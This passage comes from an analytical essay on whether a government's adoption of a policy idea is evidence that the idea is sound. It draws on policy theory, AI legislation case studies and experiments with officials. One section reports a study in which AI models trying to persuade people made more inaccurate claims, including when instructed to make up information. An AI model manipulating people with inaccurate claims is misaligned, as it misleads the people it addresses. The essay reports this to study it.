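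If timing explains an adoption, the proposal should be older than the event that prompted it, and its text should have changed little in between. Its supporters may also have offered it earlier as a solution to a different problem. A law that Idaho passed in 2019 shows some of these signs. It requires public access to the documents behind the algorithms that courts use to assess defendants before trial. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) traces its passage through hearings and votes. Supporters first presented the bill as a remedy for racial bias, but a defence lawyer objected that it was a "solution in search of a problem". The supporters then argued for the bill on grounds of transparency, and a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over algorithms in the state's Medicaid programme, which is health cover for people on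 low incomes. The lawsuit had nothing to do with bail, but it interested legislators who had opposed the bill, which eventually passed unanimously.

The timing of an accident is not evidence of whether the reasoning in an earlier paper was sound. Adoption during a policy window is not necessarily weaker evidence of soundness, though. Suppose that in a quiet year a ministry adopts 6 percent of sound proposals and 1 percent of unsound ones. After an incident, both rates rise tenfold, to 60 and 10 percent. The likelihood ratio is 6 in both cases. If staff also skip their checks in the rush, so that the ministry adopts 40 percent of unsound proposals, the ratio falls to 1.5. A reader who was 40 percent confident that a proposal was sound should then be only 50 percent confident after its adoption.

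Work done before the window opens can make up for hurried adoption. Britain's Treasury introduced "cash limits", which capped departments' spending in pounds instead of in planned volumes of services, when public spending ran out of control in the mid-1970s. Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, reports that officials had devised the system before the government of the day took office and presented it when suitable problems arose. They had also tried it on public building programmes from 1974 to 1976 before extending it. Kingdon's theory explains when cash limits were adopted, but the trial is a better reason to think the idea was sound.

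An accident can also be evidence for a paper's claims. If an amateur uses an AI model to shut down a hospital network, the attack supports the registration paper's forecast about cyberattacks, whatever the government then does, but it does not support the claim that a register would have prevented the attack.

Kingdon's theory is easy to apply after the fact, which limits how much it can prove. Almost every adoption follows some event, so identifying an earlier event does not show that timing was decisive. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis also acknowledge complaints that researchers define and measure the theory's concepts inconsistently. They counted 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the theory, of which 334 applied it.

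Government agencies seem to notice the events that match what they already care about. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, read 63 AI policy documents that the US federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020, and coded every event that the documents used to draw attention to a problem. Nearly 96 percent of these events concerned traditional matters such as military competition, technical advances and adoption by industry. By then the press had reported hiring software that disadvantaged women and wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, yet only 10 documents mentioned any scandal, disaster or protest. The documents hardly mentioned well-known warnings from figures such as Stephen Hawking. The sample leaves out Congress and private lobbying, and one person did all the coding.

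### Political fit

*Political fit* is agreement between an idea and what the adopter already wants or believes. Peter Hall's study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 is a standard account of it. Hall argues that officials work within a *policy paradigm*, a set of ideas that shapes how they see their goals, the tools for achieving them and the problems they face. He distinguishes three orders of policy change. In first-order change, governments adjust the setting of a tool, such as an interest rate. In second-order change, they replace the tool but keep the goal. In third-order change, they also change the goals and the paradigm itself.

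Britain went through a third-order change when it moved from Keynesian economics, in which the government adjusts taxes and spending to keep people in work, to monetarism, in which it controls inflation by limiting growth in the money supply. Hall traces the change to the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian theory could not explain. Officials made bad forecasts, and their improvised remedies failed. The Treasury lost its monopoly on economic advice, and newspapers and new research institutes began to promote alternatives. Margaret Thatcher and her allies then took up monetarism, won the 1979 election and appointed monetarists to key posts.

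British economists did not lead this change. Hall says they remained overwhelmingly Keynesian and that government economists were nearly as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970. Monetarism attracted Conservative politicians largely because it gave them new arguments for cutting public spending and weakening trade unions, which they already wanted to do.

Evidence still mattered, since the failures that discredited the old approach were real, and a rival group of economists at Cambridge lost credibility when its predictions failed in 1975–76. But the failure of one theory does not show that its replacement is right. In 1980 the government announced strict targets for the money supply, which were monetarism's main technical recommendation. It had all but abandoned them by 1985, but it kept inflation as its priority, the part of monetarism that matched the Conservatives' goals.

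In the three smaller, second-order changes Hall examined, the officials who operated the policy pushed to replace the existing tool because it was not working. This suggests that adoption is better evidence of a sound analysis when it adjusts an existing system. A new government that makes halting dangerous AI its first priority has mainly revealed its own views, while a regulator that moves a registration threshold after two years of reading the entries has learned something about thresholds.

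Blyth (2013), in *Paradigms and Paradox*, objects that Hall relies on two different logics of learning, one of which Blyth calls "Bayesian". A change of paradigm after repeated failures is some evidence for the new paradigm if governments learn as Bayes' rule prescribes, but much weaker evidence if politics settles what counts as a failure. Hall's own history contains elements of both processes.

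Fit can also affect how officials read. Psychologists call the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome *motivated reasoning*. An official who likes a paper's conclusion looks for a reason to accept it and soon finds one, while an official who dislikes it looks for mistakes. Both may feel that they are weighing the evidence fairly, so good faith does not guarantee a fair test. Suppose that one check passes 80 percent of sound papers and 30 percent of unsound ones, and that an official adopts a welcome paper if it passes one check but an unwelcome paper only if it passes two, done with different methods. Adoption then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 for a welcome paper and 7.1 for an unwelcome one. A reader who initially thought each paper 40 percent likely to be sound should, on learning of its adoption, move to 64 percent for the welcome paper and 83 percent for the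 unwelcome one.

If an adopter took up research because it fit a goal, we would expect the adopter to have held that goal before the research appeared and to have used only the parts that agree with it. We would also expect parties with different goals to cite different studies, and researchers have measured this in US policy documents.

The federal documents in Schiff's study show selective adoption of this kind. Of the 63 documents, 57 discussed ethics and 59 discussed innovation, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Officials often treated ethical aims as a means to something else, for example by presenting public trust as a way to increase the use of AI. More than half of the solutions they proposed were of four conventional kinds: cooperation, research and wider use of AI, better access to data, and training for workers. Schiff suggests that broader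 ethical proposals, such as action on inequality, may have gone beyond what American policymakers would accept, but the documents do not record why officials left ideas out.

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of Congress. Public discussion led Congress to pay more attention to AI, but only when the public was talking about AI's economic side.

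In state politics, the same idea can fit at one moment and clash at another. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and found that 73 percent regarded the social and ethical risks of AI as a major concern, with little difference between the parties. But the parties divided over what to do, with 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted replied, so the percentages are rough, but four state laws that the researchers also studied show a similar division.

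In 2019 Illinois required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews, and to get their consent. The bill passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required certain employers to report the race of applicants and hires. It had no enforcement provisions, but some Republicans voted against it because it touched a subject on which the parties already disagreed. The amendment could have lost their votes even if the evidence about AI in hiring was no weaker than in 2019.

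Jacobson and colleagues call one response to this problem *subsystem shopping*, moving an issue into whichever policy area has the easiest politics. Colorado legislators passed a law on AI in insurance along party lines in 2021. In 2022 they restricted facial recognition in both schools and policing, with some Republican support. Combining the two areas seems to have kept the bill out of the usual argument about crime. A supporter of registering large training runs could likewise present it as consumer protection, defence or energy planning without changing the analysis. The researchers studied only laws that passed, so they could not observe how often such efforts fail.

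An idea's fit with an adopter's goal is the weakest evidence that the idea is correct when the goal is a party's long-standing position and the research came later. Fit is stronger evidence when the goal comes from experience, as it might for an agency that has run other registers for decades.

### Messenger credibility

When politicians do not understand a problem, they often look for someone who does. In the introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) developed the idea of the *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical project. Economists as a whole are a profession, but a group of economists who hold one theory of development and work together to put it into practice could be an epistemic community.

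Networks of experts gain influence in stages. A crisis or a technical problem leaves leaders unsure what to do, and sometimes unsure where their own interests lie. They ask the experts, who explain the causes and narrow the options. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries or international bodies, where they build their assumptions into routine procedures. Other countries pick up the ideas from colleagues abroad. If an idea spread this way, countries where the experts had access should have acted differently from similar countries where they did not, and the same few people should be involved in several adoptions.

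Haas wrote that epistemic communities "do not necessarily generate truth" and that his main concern was their political influence. He also noted that leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and that the advisers can still end up changing that policy. Weiss's categories can therefore overlap within a single decision.

Trust in an expert is informative to the extent that the expert earned it by being right about similar questions. Suppose a ministry adopts whatever a respected machine-learning scientist recommends. If she endorses 60 percent of sound papers about what models can do and 15 percent of unsound ones, the ministry is four times as likely to adopt a sound paper as an unsound one, a ratio of 4. If she cannot judge papers on the legal design of a register and endorses 40 percent of them whether or not they are sound, the ratio is 1. The ministry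 may not notice that it has moved from one kind of question to the other. Haas cites an argument that scientists often have influence well beyond the subjects they trained in.

Haas gives one reason to trust these networks more than lobbyists. He expected their members to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. But that safeguard works only if such evidence can be obtained. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes how American experts shaped nuclear arms control. Because no nuclear war had taken place between the powers, leaders relied on the experts' abstract models, which were influential because they were scientific and technical. AI strategy researchers who model a catastrophe that has not happened are in a similar position. Their standing has to come from other work, such as machine learning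 or economics, or from the apparent rigour of the model.

Deference can lead a government to adopt a mistaken analysis even in a field with plenty of data, as a British case shows. Around 1970, the Bank of England concluded from a long series of studies that the demand for money was stable enough for it to control credit mainly through interest rates. Hall reports that the Treasury lacked the expertise to examine the new scheme fully, gave it a cursory review and recommended it to ministers as a way to increase competition between banks. The Bank's calculation was wrong, and when lending grew faster than expected, the prime minister also resisted the interest-rate rises that the Bank wanted. The money supply rose by 60 percent in 1972–73, and the government brought back direct controls. The Treasury's approval had added almost nothing to the evidence for the scheme, because it rested on the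 same studies.

Credibility also depends on the audience. When Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators whom they should listen to about AI, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups on AI's ethical and social effects. All six academics who testified on Colorado's facial recognition bill supported it, and it won some Republican votes. No academics testified on the state's insurance bill, which won no Republican votes. This is weak evidence that the academics made the difference, because insurers opposed the insurance bill as a bloc, while users of facial recognition were divided over the other bill.

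Experts in AI strategy disagree, and Haas observed that when scientists split into factions, politics tends to settle the issue. A leader can then choose an expert because that expert agrees with the government, and the choice can be mistaken for trust in the expert. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) criticizes most research on epistemic communities for looking narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases, which makes it hard to say how often experts prevail.

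### Simplicity

An idea has to pass through many people to become a working rule. A researcher explains it to an adviser, who briefs a minister, who instructs a drafter, and eventually an inspector has to apply it. None of them has much time, so an idea passes through more easily if they can state it in a sentence, measure it with a number and administer it with existing staff.

The same process tends to remove qualifications. Suppose a paper recommends a rule with three qualifications, and each has an 80 percent chance of surviving each time the idea changes hands. After five handovers, there is a 33 percent chance that a given qualification remains and less than a 4 percent chance that all three do. The adopted version should therefore be shorter than the original, with its numbers intact but its qualifications missing. Governments run the same risk with compute thresholds. Kingdon similarly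 found that specialists often slim proposals down to make their cost tolerable.

Idaho's bill on pretrial algorithms originally required that the tools be shown to be free of bias. Legislators dropped this requirement because they could not agree that it was technically possible, and the final law required only openness. Federal agencies had the same trouble with ethics. In a 2019 document quoted by Schiff, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for the US government, reported broad agreement that standards must take account of ethics but said it was unclear how to do this. Privacy was taken up more successfully, perhaps because engineers could offer a technical fix. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, makes a related distinction between problems that are legible to leaders and those that are not.

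Monetarism also gained support partly because it was simple. Its advocates said that a government could end inflation and discipline the unions by holding to one target for the growth of the money supply. Voters and ministers could understand that more easily than several years of wage negotiations.

Simple ideas are easier to check. Anyone can compare a published target with the figures. When the British government repeatedly missed its targets, Bank and Treasury officials could point to the failure and persuade ministers to look at other measures. A vague commitment to "sound money" could have lasted much longer without an obvious failure. A simple causal claim also has fewer parts that could be false, provided it leaves out nothing important.

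People can check a simple rule, but an institution may not have done so before adopting it. People also check the parts that are easy to measure. For example, officials could quickly find out whether companies had registered their training runs, but spend years unable to say whether registration had prevented an accident. A simple rule that an institution keeps after its results become public is therefore better evidence of sound analysis than one it has just announced, if the results concern the claim in question.

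### Coalition convenience

The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the *advocacy coalition framework* in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. In his account, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists form alliances around shared beliefs, which come in three layers. At the centre are basic values, such as how much to trust markets. Next are beliefs about the policy area, such as whether AI companies can regulate themselves, and the outer layer is details, such as the right threshold for a register.

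Each coalition looks for research that supports its beliefs and for a level of government where it can win. Members readily change their minds about details in response to new evidence, but they defend their core beliefs. Large changes usually need an outside shock, such as an election or an economic crisis, that gives another coalition control. Under these conditions, the adoption of an idea mostly shows which coalition won. If Sabatier was right, researchers' positions on AI should line up with their allies' positions on other subjects, and a change of government should undo more policies than a change in the evidence does.

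Sabatier expected opposing coalitions to learn from each other mainly where they shared good data and an accepted theory, and where a respected professional forum forced them to answer each other. Agreement under those conditions would be good evidence that an analysis was sound. AI strategy has some shared data, for example on computing power, but little accepted theory about how governments or advanced models will behave.

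Coalitions on a new issue are also less settled. Jacobson and colleagues attribute the early cooperation on AI laws partly to the lack of fixed alliances and party positions, and found that the cooperation weakened as lobbying became more organised.

A different kind of alliance brings together people who share almost no beliefs. The economist Bruce Yandle described it in 1983 with the example of American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians an argument they could repeat in public. Bootleggers, the illegal sellers, profited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. If a policy has this kind of support, we should expect some of its backers to profit in ways the public argument does not mention, and to take an interest in the policy's detailed wording.

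Idaho's algorithm law fits Yandle's description well. Bail insurers lose business when courts use risk assessments to release defendants without payment. The director of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting the bill. He testified in favour of transparency, an aim that civil liberties groups could share. The association of criminal defence lawyers opposed the bill because it would obstruct bail reform.

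The insurers' support is weak evidence on whether secret algorithms treat defendants unfairly, since they had reason to support the bill either way. It is some evidence that the law would slow the spread of risk assessments, because the insurers knew their own business and chose to spend effort supporting the bill. If a large AI company backs a registration scheme, an outsider could similarly infer that the company expects to be able to tolerate it. The company may also expect smaller rivals to struggle. Neither expectation is evidence that registration prevents accidents.

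Even a large majority can conceal disagreement. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that both parties accepted light rules on AI, such as notifying job applicants, because they hoped for different results. Democrats may have seen a first step towards stricter law, and Republicans an easy way to avoid it. The researchers call this a "pseudo-consensus". The two forecasts contradict each other, so the vote cannot be evidence for both.

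Support from people with opposed interests is stronger evidence when each side has tested the same claim. If a company that would lose money under the register and a campaign group that wants a much stricter law both recount the firms and get nine, their agreement is strong evidence that the count is right. An outsider needs to know what each of them examined, which a list of supporters does not show.

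Several of these factors usually act together. Howlett et al. (2016), in *Moving Policy Theory Forward*, argue that neither Kingdon's model nor Sabatier's explains all of policy-making. But each factor leaves evidence that an outsider can look for in drafts, hearings and dates.

| Factor | Trace it leaves | Does it weaken adoption as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The proposal is older than the event that prompted adoption, and its text has hardly changed | Only if haste replaced checking; an earlier trial can make up for it |
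| Political fit | The adopter already held the goal, and took only the parts of the analysis that agreed with it | Usually, especially when the adoption changes goals; adoption against the adopter's preference is stronger evidence |
| Messenger credibility | The same few advisers recur, and officials cite the person more than the argument | Yes, if the adviser has no record on that kind of question or the adopter relied on the same studies |
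| Simplicity | The number or slogan survives, and the conditions disappear | Somewhat at first; less if the rule stays in force after public results have tested it |
| Coalition convenience | Supporters give incompatible reasons, or gain in ways that the public argument leaves out | Yes, for the stated reason; no, if opposed parties each tested the same claim |

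## Experiments on how officials respond to evidence

Drafts, hearings and dates can suggest why one institution adopted one idea, but they cannot show how often officials would have adopted a worse one. Experiments come closer to showing this. If a researcher randomly chooses which officials see a study, or which version they see, the groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their later decisions is probably due to the study.

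Many experiments measure the influence of research by giving it to some officials and not to others. The likelihood ratio depends on whether officials treat strong evidence differently from weak evidence, which fewer experiments have tested. The results so far suggest that research influences officials, but that they often give weak evidence nearly as much weight as strong evidence.

### Research that changed what governments did

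Some of the best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil, where mayors control much of local policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. One took place at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, where the researchers invited a random 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described several randomised trials of such letters, including one in Peru in which a simple reminder had raised tax compliance by 10 percent.

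About 38 percent of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether their government sent reminders. In the control group, 32 percent of governments did, and attending the session raised that figure by 10 percentage points. Across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the average increase was about 4 points.

Mayors may have responded to something other than the evidence. If the session had worked by reminding them that tax collection mattered, they should also have adopted other tax policies, but Hjort and colleagues found no increase in one common alternative, financial incentives for paying. Mayors who attended and their tax staff also came to think the letters more effective. Still, the researchers acknowledge that a recommendation without any findings might have worked as well. Every trial in the session was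 rigorous, so the experiment cannot show whether mayors would have rejected letters backed by poor evidence.

The conditions were also favourable. Reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, the mayors wanted more revenue, and the invitation came from an association that most municipalities belong to.

Legislators also respond to help from researchers. *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (Social Science Space, 2024) reports that members of the US Congress randomly matched with researchers introduced 23 percent more bills that referred to research evidence. Some of those references may have been added only to support bills already written. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a scholar who had randomly assigned research briefings on bills in a state legislature described the effect as real but "relatively modest".

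### How far officials change their minds

In their other experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials want research findings, a step before adopting them. They asked 764 Brazilian officials, almost half of them mayors, to predict how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. Each official then received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what one study had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about 36 US dollars, and 99 percent offered at least one. These officials wanted the findings, though they were spending tickets they had been given and not their municipality's budget.

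After learning the result, officials on average put about one-third of the weight on the study and two-thirds on their earlier opinion. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and read about a gain of 0.1 would then expect about 0.3. However, 28 percent did not change their estimate and 15 percent moved away from the finding. Some of this may be rounding, because officials could only answer in steps of 0.1. *Understanding Education Policy Preferences* (Crawfurd, Hares and colleagues, 2021) also found that evidence changed beliefs among more than 900 senior education officials in 35 low- and middle-income countries.

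*Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) asked 2,079 state and local education officials in the United States to predict how charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would affect maths scores in one city. Some officials then saw a forecast by fellow officials (a gain of 0.04 standard deviations), and others saw researchers' estimate from earlier studies (0.25). The measured gain was 0.22, so officials who moved their predictions towards the researchers' estimate became more accurate.

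In Nakajima's experiment, officials put about 35 percent of the weight on the researchers' estimate and 25 percent on their colleagues' forecast. Six weeks later, the weight on the researchers' estimate had dropped to 7 percent, but it was still 20 percent among officials who had also read a short, plain account of how the researchers reached it. This is a reason for strategy researchers to explain their reasoning as well as their conclusions. However, officials' continued reliance on an estimate does not show that it is correct, and Nakajima did not test whether a plausible explanation of a bad method would have the same effect.

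The officials' recommendations hardly changed. In the follow-up, Nakajima asked them to rank five issues for their local education agency, which would consider the answers. Those who had read the estimate and the explanation did not rank charter schools significantly higher, even in districts like the one described. The ranking is a crude test, because an official can believe that charter schools work and still think other problems are more urgent.

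Officials may also update more readily on welcome results. Vivalt and Coville (2023, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*) studied 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 percent were government policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw new results, and then assigned probabilities again. One of the new results was two percentage points better or worse than the participant had predicted.

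Participants put more weight on the results when the news was good, by 0.17 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the results and 1 means adopting them fully. When Vivalt and Coville excluded participants whose weights fell outside that range, the difference shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Hjort and colleagues found no such difference among Brazilian officials, so the evidence that officials give more weight to good news is mixed.

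The evidence for overconfidence is more consistent. Vivalt and Coville also varied the confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is, and participants seemed to pay them too little attention. In a simulation based on their answers, a typical participant who had read six studies would expect a gain of 4.5 points, while someone applying Bayes' rule would expect 4.1. The participant's range of plausible effects would also be too narrow, at 2.2 points instead of 3.2. Researchers were not detectably less biased than policymakers, so a strategy paper may already be overconfident when it reaches an official.

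Participants took more notice of uncertainty when money was involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small real fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one answer chosen at random. Participants who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the fund to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Survey answers may therefore understate how much care officials take over a budget.

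### Whether officials prefer stronger studies

Nakajima also tested whether officials prefer better research. Each official saw pairs of studies about charter schools, without their results, and chose the one they thought would be more useful for a decision. Increasing a study's sample from 500 to 2,000 students made officials 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose it, and using ten sites instead of one made them 14 points more likely. They also preferred studies from places like their own.

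The officials had no clear preference between an experiment and a plain comparison, although US federal law directs education officials to rank experiments highest. The experiment compared students who had won a place at a charter school by lottery with those who had lost. The plain comparison was between students at charter schools and students at ordinary schools, who may differ in many other ways. Officials who scored better on a test of scientific reasoning chose experiments more often, by 1.3 points for each correct answer out of 11.

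Officials elsewhere responded in the same way. The Center for Global Development reports that telling officials a study was a randomised trial had no effect on whether they changed their beliefs. In Brazil, officials offered about 9 percent more lottery tickets for large studies than for small ones, and gave large studies more weight, but less than their size warranted. The Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. If sample size were all that mattered, officials should have given the Colombian study 10.9 times as much weight relative to their prior opinions as they gave the Jamaican one, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much.

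They also did not prefer studies from Colombia and Jamaica to studies from the United States, although Brazil's income is closer to that of the first two. They were not offered a Brazilian study, and officials do seem to value local evidence. In *Evaluating Use of Evidence in U.S. State Governments*, civil servants preferred evidence from their own state. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) found that policymakers would accept a programme with a 6.4-point smaller effect on enrolment if it had a formal evaluation from the same country. A local expert's recommendation was worth almost as much, at 5.4 points. This fits the theory that a trusted messenger can substitute for evidence.

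The most recent of these experiments tested the most features at once. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026, *What policymakers want*) showed 1,713 US city and county employees pairs of imaginary programmes to prevent evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. They randomly varied 15 features of each programme and asked employees which one, if either, they would recommend.

| Change in the programme's description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
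|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

Only 0.7 percent of the people whom the researchers emailed took part, about 72 percent of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and their choices had no consequences. Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of a likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that officials recommend 40 percent of programmes whose evidence is weak on all of the last three rows. If the three effects add up, officials recommend 49.6 percent of programmes whose evidence is strong on all three. The ratio is 1.24,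 so a reader who was 40 percent confident that a programme's evidence was strong should be 45 percent confident after learning that officials recommended it. Better politics alone would raise the recommendation rate for programmes with weak evidence to 48.9 percent.

Even this small advantage could disappear. Officials gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from focus groups or a randomised experiment, and Vivalt and Coville point out that studies with little statistical power tend to exaggerate effects. If 60 percent of the weak studies and 30 percent of the strong ones reported a large effect, and the rest reported none, officials would recommend 56.8 percent of the programmes with weak evidence and 58 percent of those with strong evidence, a ratio of 1.02.

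Spohn and colleagues also found a *halo effect*, meaning that one attractive feature improved people's opinion of the others. Employees trusted an evaluation more when it reported a large effect, even though nothing else about it differed. The lay people who rated the bypass decision by its outcome made a similar mistake.

The wording of a result also mattered. In the housing example, a fall in evictions from 6 to 4.5 percent can be stated as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25 percent. Large effects were over 10 percentage points more likely to win a recommendation when stated as percentage changes than in either of the other two forms. A strategy paper can similarly describe the same effect as halving the risk of a disaster or as cutting it from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

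### Small and large effects

Officials prefer large effects to small ones but do not distinguish well between large and very large ones. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would support funding various hypothetical programmes. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the final outcome or only an intermediate one. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* reports a sample of 192 employees from 22 agencies.

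If an official valued programmes in proportion to their total effect, a 1 percent larger effect would raise the valuation by 1 percent. Among these employees it rose by 0.33 percent. At that rate, a programme with ten times the effect would seem only about 2.1 times as valuable. In a sample of the general public, the valuation rose by 0.21 percent.

Part of this could be a reasonable preference, since an agency may gain something from launching a new programme whatever its size. But two simple aids raised the figure from 0.33. Presenting two similar programmes side by side raised it to 0.59, so that ten times the effect would seem about 3.9 times as valuable, and a calculation of the yearly cost per person raised it to 0.53. Apparently many officials cared about scale but found it hard to turn the numbers into a judgement of value.

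This matters for AI strategy because its papers differ enormously in the size of the effects they predict. One paper might estimate that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost a country a hundred million dollars a year, and another might estimate a hundred billion. An official who reads only one of them may respond in much the same way to either, so the response would reveal little about whether the official believed the number. Funders who compare many proposals at once are better able to respond to the size of an effect, if the proposals state their expected effects in the same units.

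### Emails about AI policy

Only one of these experiments with officials was about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators. Some received a story, such as one about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. Others received factual information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Every email also invited the legislator to an online seminar on AI.

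*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that legislators' engagement was 28 percent higher than in the control group when they received expert information, and 34 percent higher when they received a story. It concludes that stories were as effective as expert information. These percentages are relative increases, so they do not mean that a third of legislators responded. Emails about ethics also did as well as emails about economic competition.

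The experiment recorded whether someone clicked on a link, registered for the seminar or attended it. Nobody measured what legislators believed afterwards, how they voted or whether they introduced a bill, so the experiment measured only the lowest level of adoption. A legislator may click on a striking story and then rely on a technical report to draft the law.

The emails did not vary in quality either. As far as the published accounts show, the stories were true, and wrongful arrests are relevant evidence about facial recognition. The experiment therefore shows that expert information has no advantage over stories in attracting attention, but it does not show that legislators prefer bad analysis. A poor strategy paper that opens with a vivid incident is at least as likely to be read as a good one that opens with a forecast.

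Legislatures with more staff and resources also engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Those legislators may have been looking for a place to start, in which case the first analysis to reach them could have unusual influence. The experiment is old for research on AI policy. Schiff and Schiff found that the framing results did not depend on party, but Jacobson and colleagues ask whether AI policy is becoming more polarised than it was in those years.

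### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Experiments with officials seldom compare true information with false information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, but their 76,977 participants were ordinary British adults, not officials. Participants talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers used an AI model, checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

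The most persuasive simple instruction was to use facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive. Models that followed it made many more claims, but a smaller share of them were accurate. For a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under others. Training that rewarded persuasive replies also made models less accurate on average. The researchers estimated that a system using every method to best effect would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

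False claims seem to have persuaded people no more than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A different kind of training made models about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness unchanged. Participants seem to have responded to the number of claims, true or not, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points of persuasion. If so, a model's success in persuading them was almost no evidence that it was accurate.

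The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas a ministry can take weeks over a paper and ask its own analysts to check the claims. Officials who skip these checks may be no better protected than the participants. A policy organisation could get the same result without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it tests ten drafts of a brief on readers and publishes the one that convinces the most of them. If the most convincing drafts make the most claims, and the writers had the least time to check those drafts, the published brief will tend to be less accurate than the average draft.

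### Why AI strategy is a harder case

The experiments with officials mostly concern programmes with measurable effects. A paper on registering large training runs has no sample size or randomised result, only a forecast and an argument. Officials who give little weight to such visible signs of quality are unlikely to do better when they have to judge an argument for themselves.

They also have less to compare a forecast with. In Nakajima's experiment, the education officials who were least certain beforehand shifted their beliefs most towards the information they received, as they should under Bayes' rule. But an official who knows little about advanced AI may be swayed as much by a bad paper as by a good one, unless something else in the paper reveals its quality.

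The surveys also leave out most of what happens between an official's opinion and a law. An official who favours a register still needs a budget, staff and allies, and a city government may not run a programme even after testing it. Each step could add a check on quality or remove one. Officials who handle AI policy may have more technical training than the local employees in Spohn's sample. Nakajima's results on scientific reasoning suggest that such training helps, which would raise the likelihood ratio for agencies with strong technical staff.

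An experiment could estimate the ratio for AI strategy more directly. A researcher would write a sound and an unsound version of the registration paper, with the same recommendation, length and style, and make sure a careful reader could tell them apart. The researcher would then randomly assign each official one version and record how many with each version recommended the register.

The difficulty is finding enough officials. If 45 percent recommended the register after reading the sound version and 40 percent after reading the unsound one, a researcher would need about 1,500 officials in each group, each judging one paper, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few governments have that many people working on advanced AI, and the people who do this work may not answer surveys. Spohn and colleagues had to contact more than 227,000 local employees to get their sample.

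## Adoption of ideas whose merit had already been measured

In fields other than AI strategy, researchers have sometimes tested many ideas, measured how well each one worked and then recorded which ones institutions kept. Researchers can use these records to measure a likelihood ratio instead of inventing one. The records also show what institutions did, whereas most of the experiments with officials recorded survey choices.

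### Seventy-three trials in thirty cities

The best record of this kind comes from American cities. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation, helps governments test "nudges", small changes in wording or presentation meant to influence what people do. Between 2015 and 2019 its North American office ran randomised trials with city departments. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines received the city's usual letter and others a simpler one, and the city counted how many in each group paid within three months.

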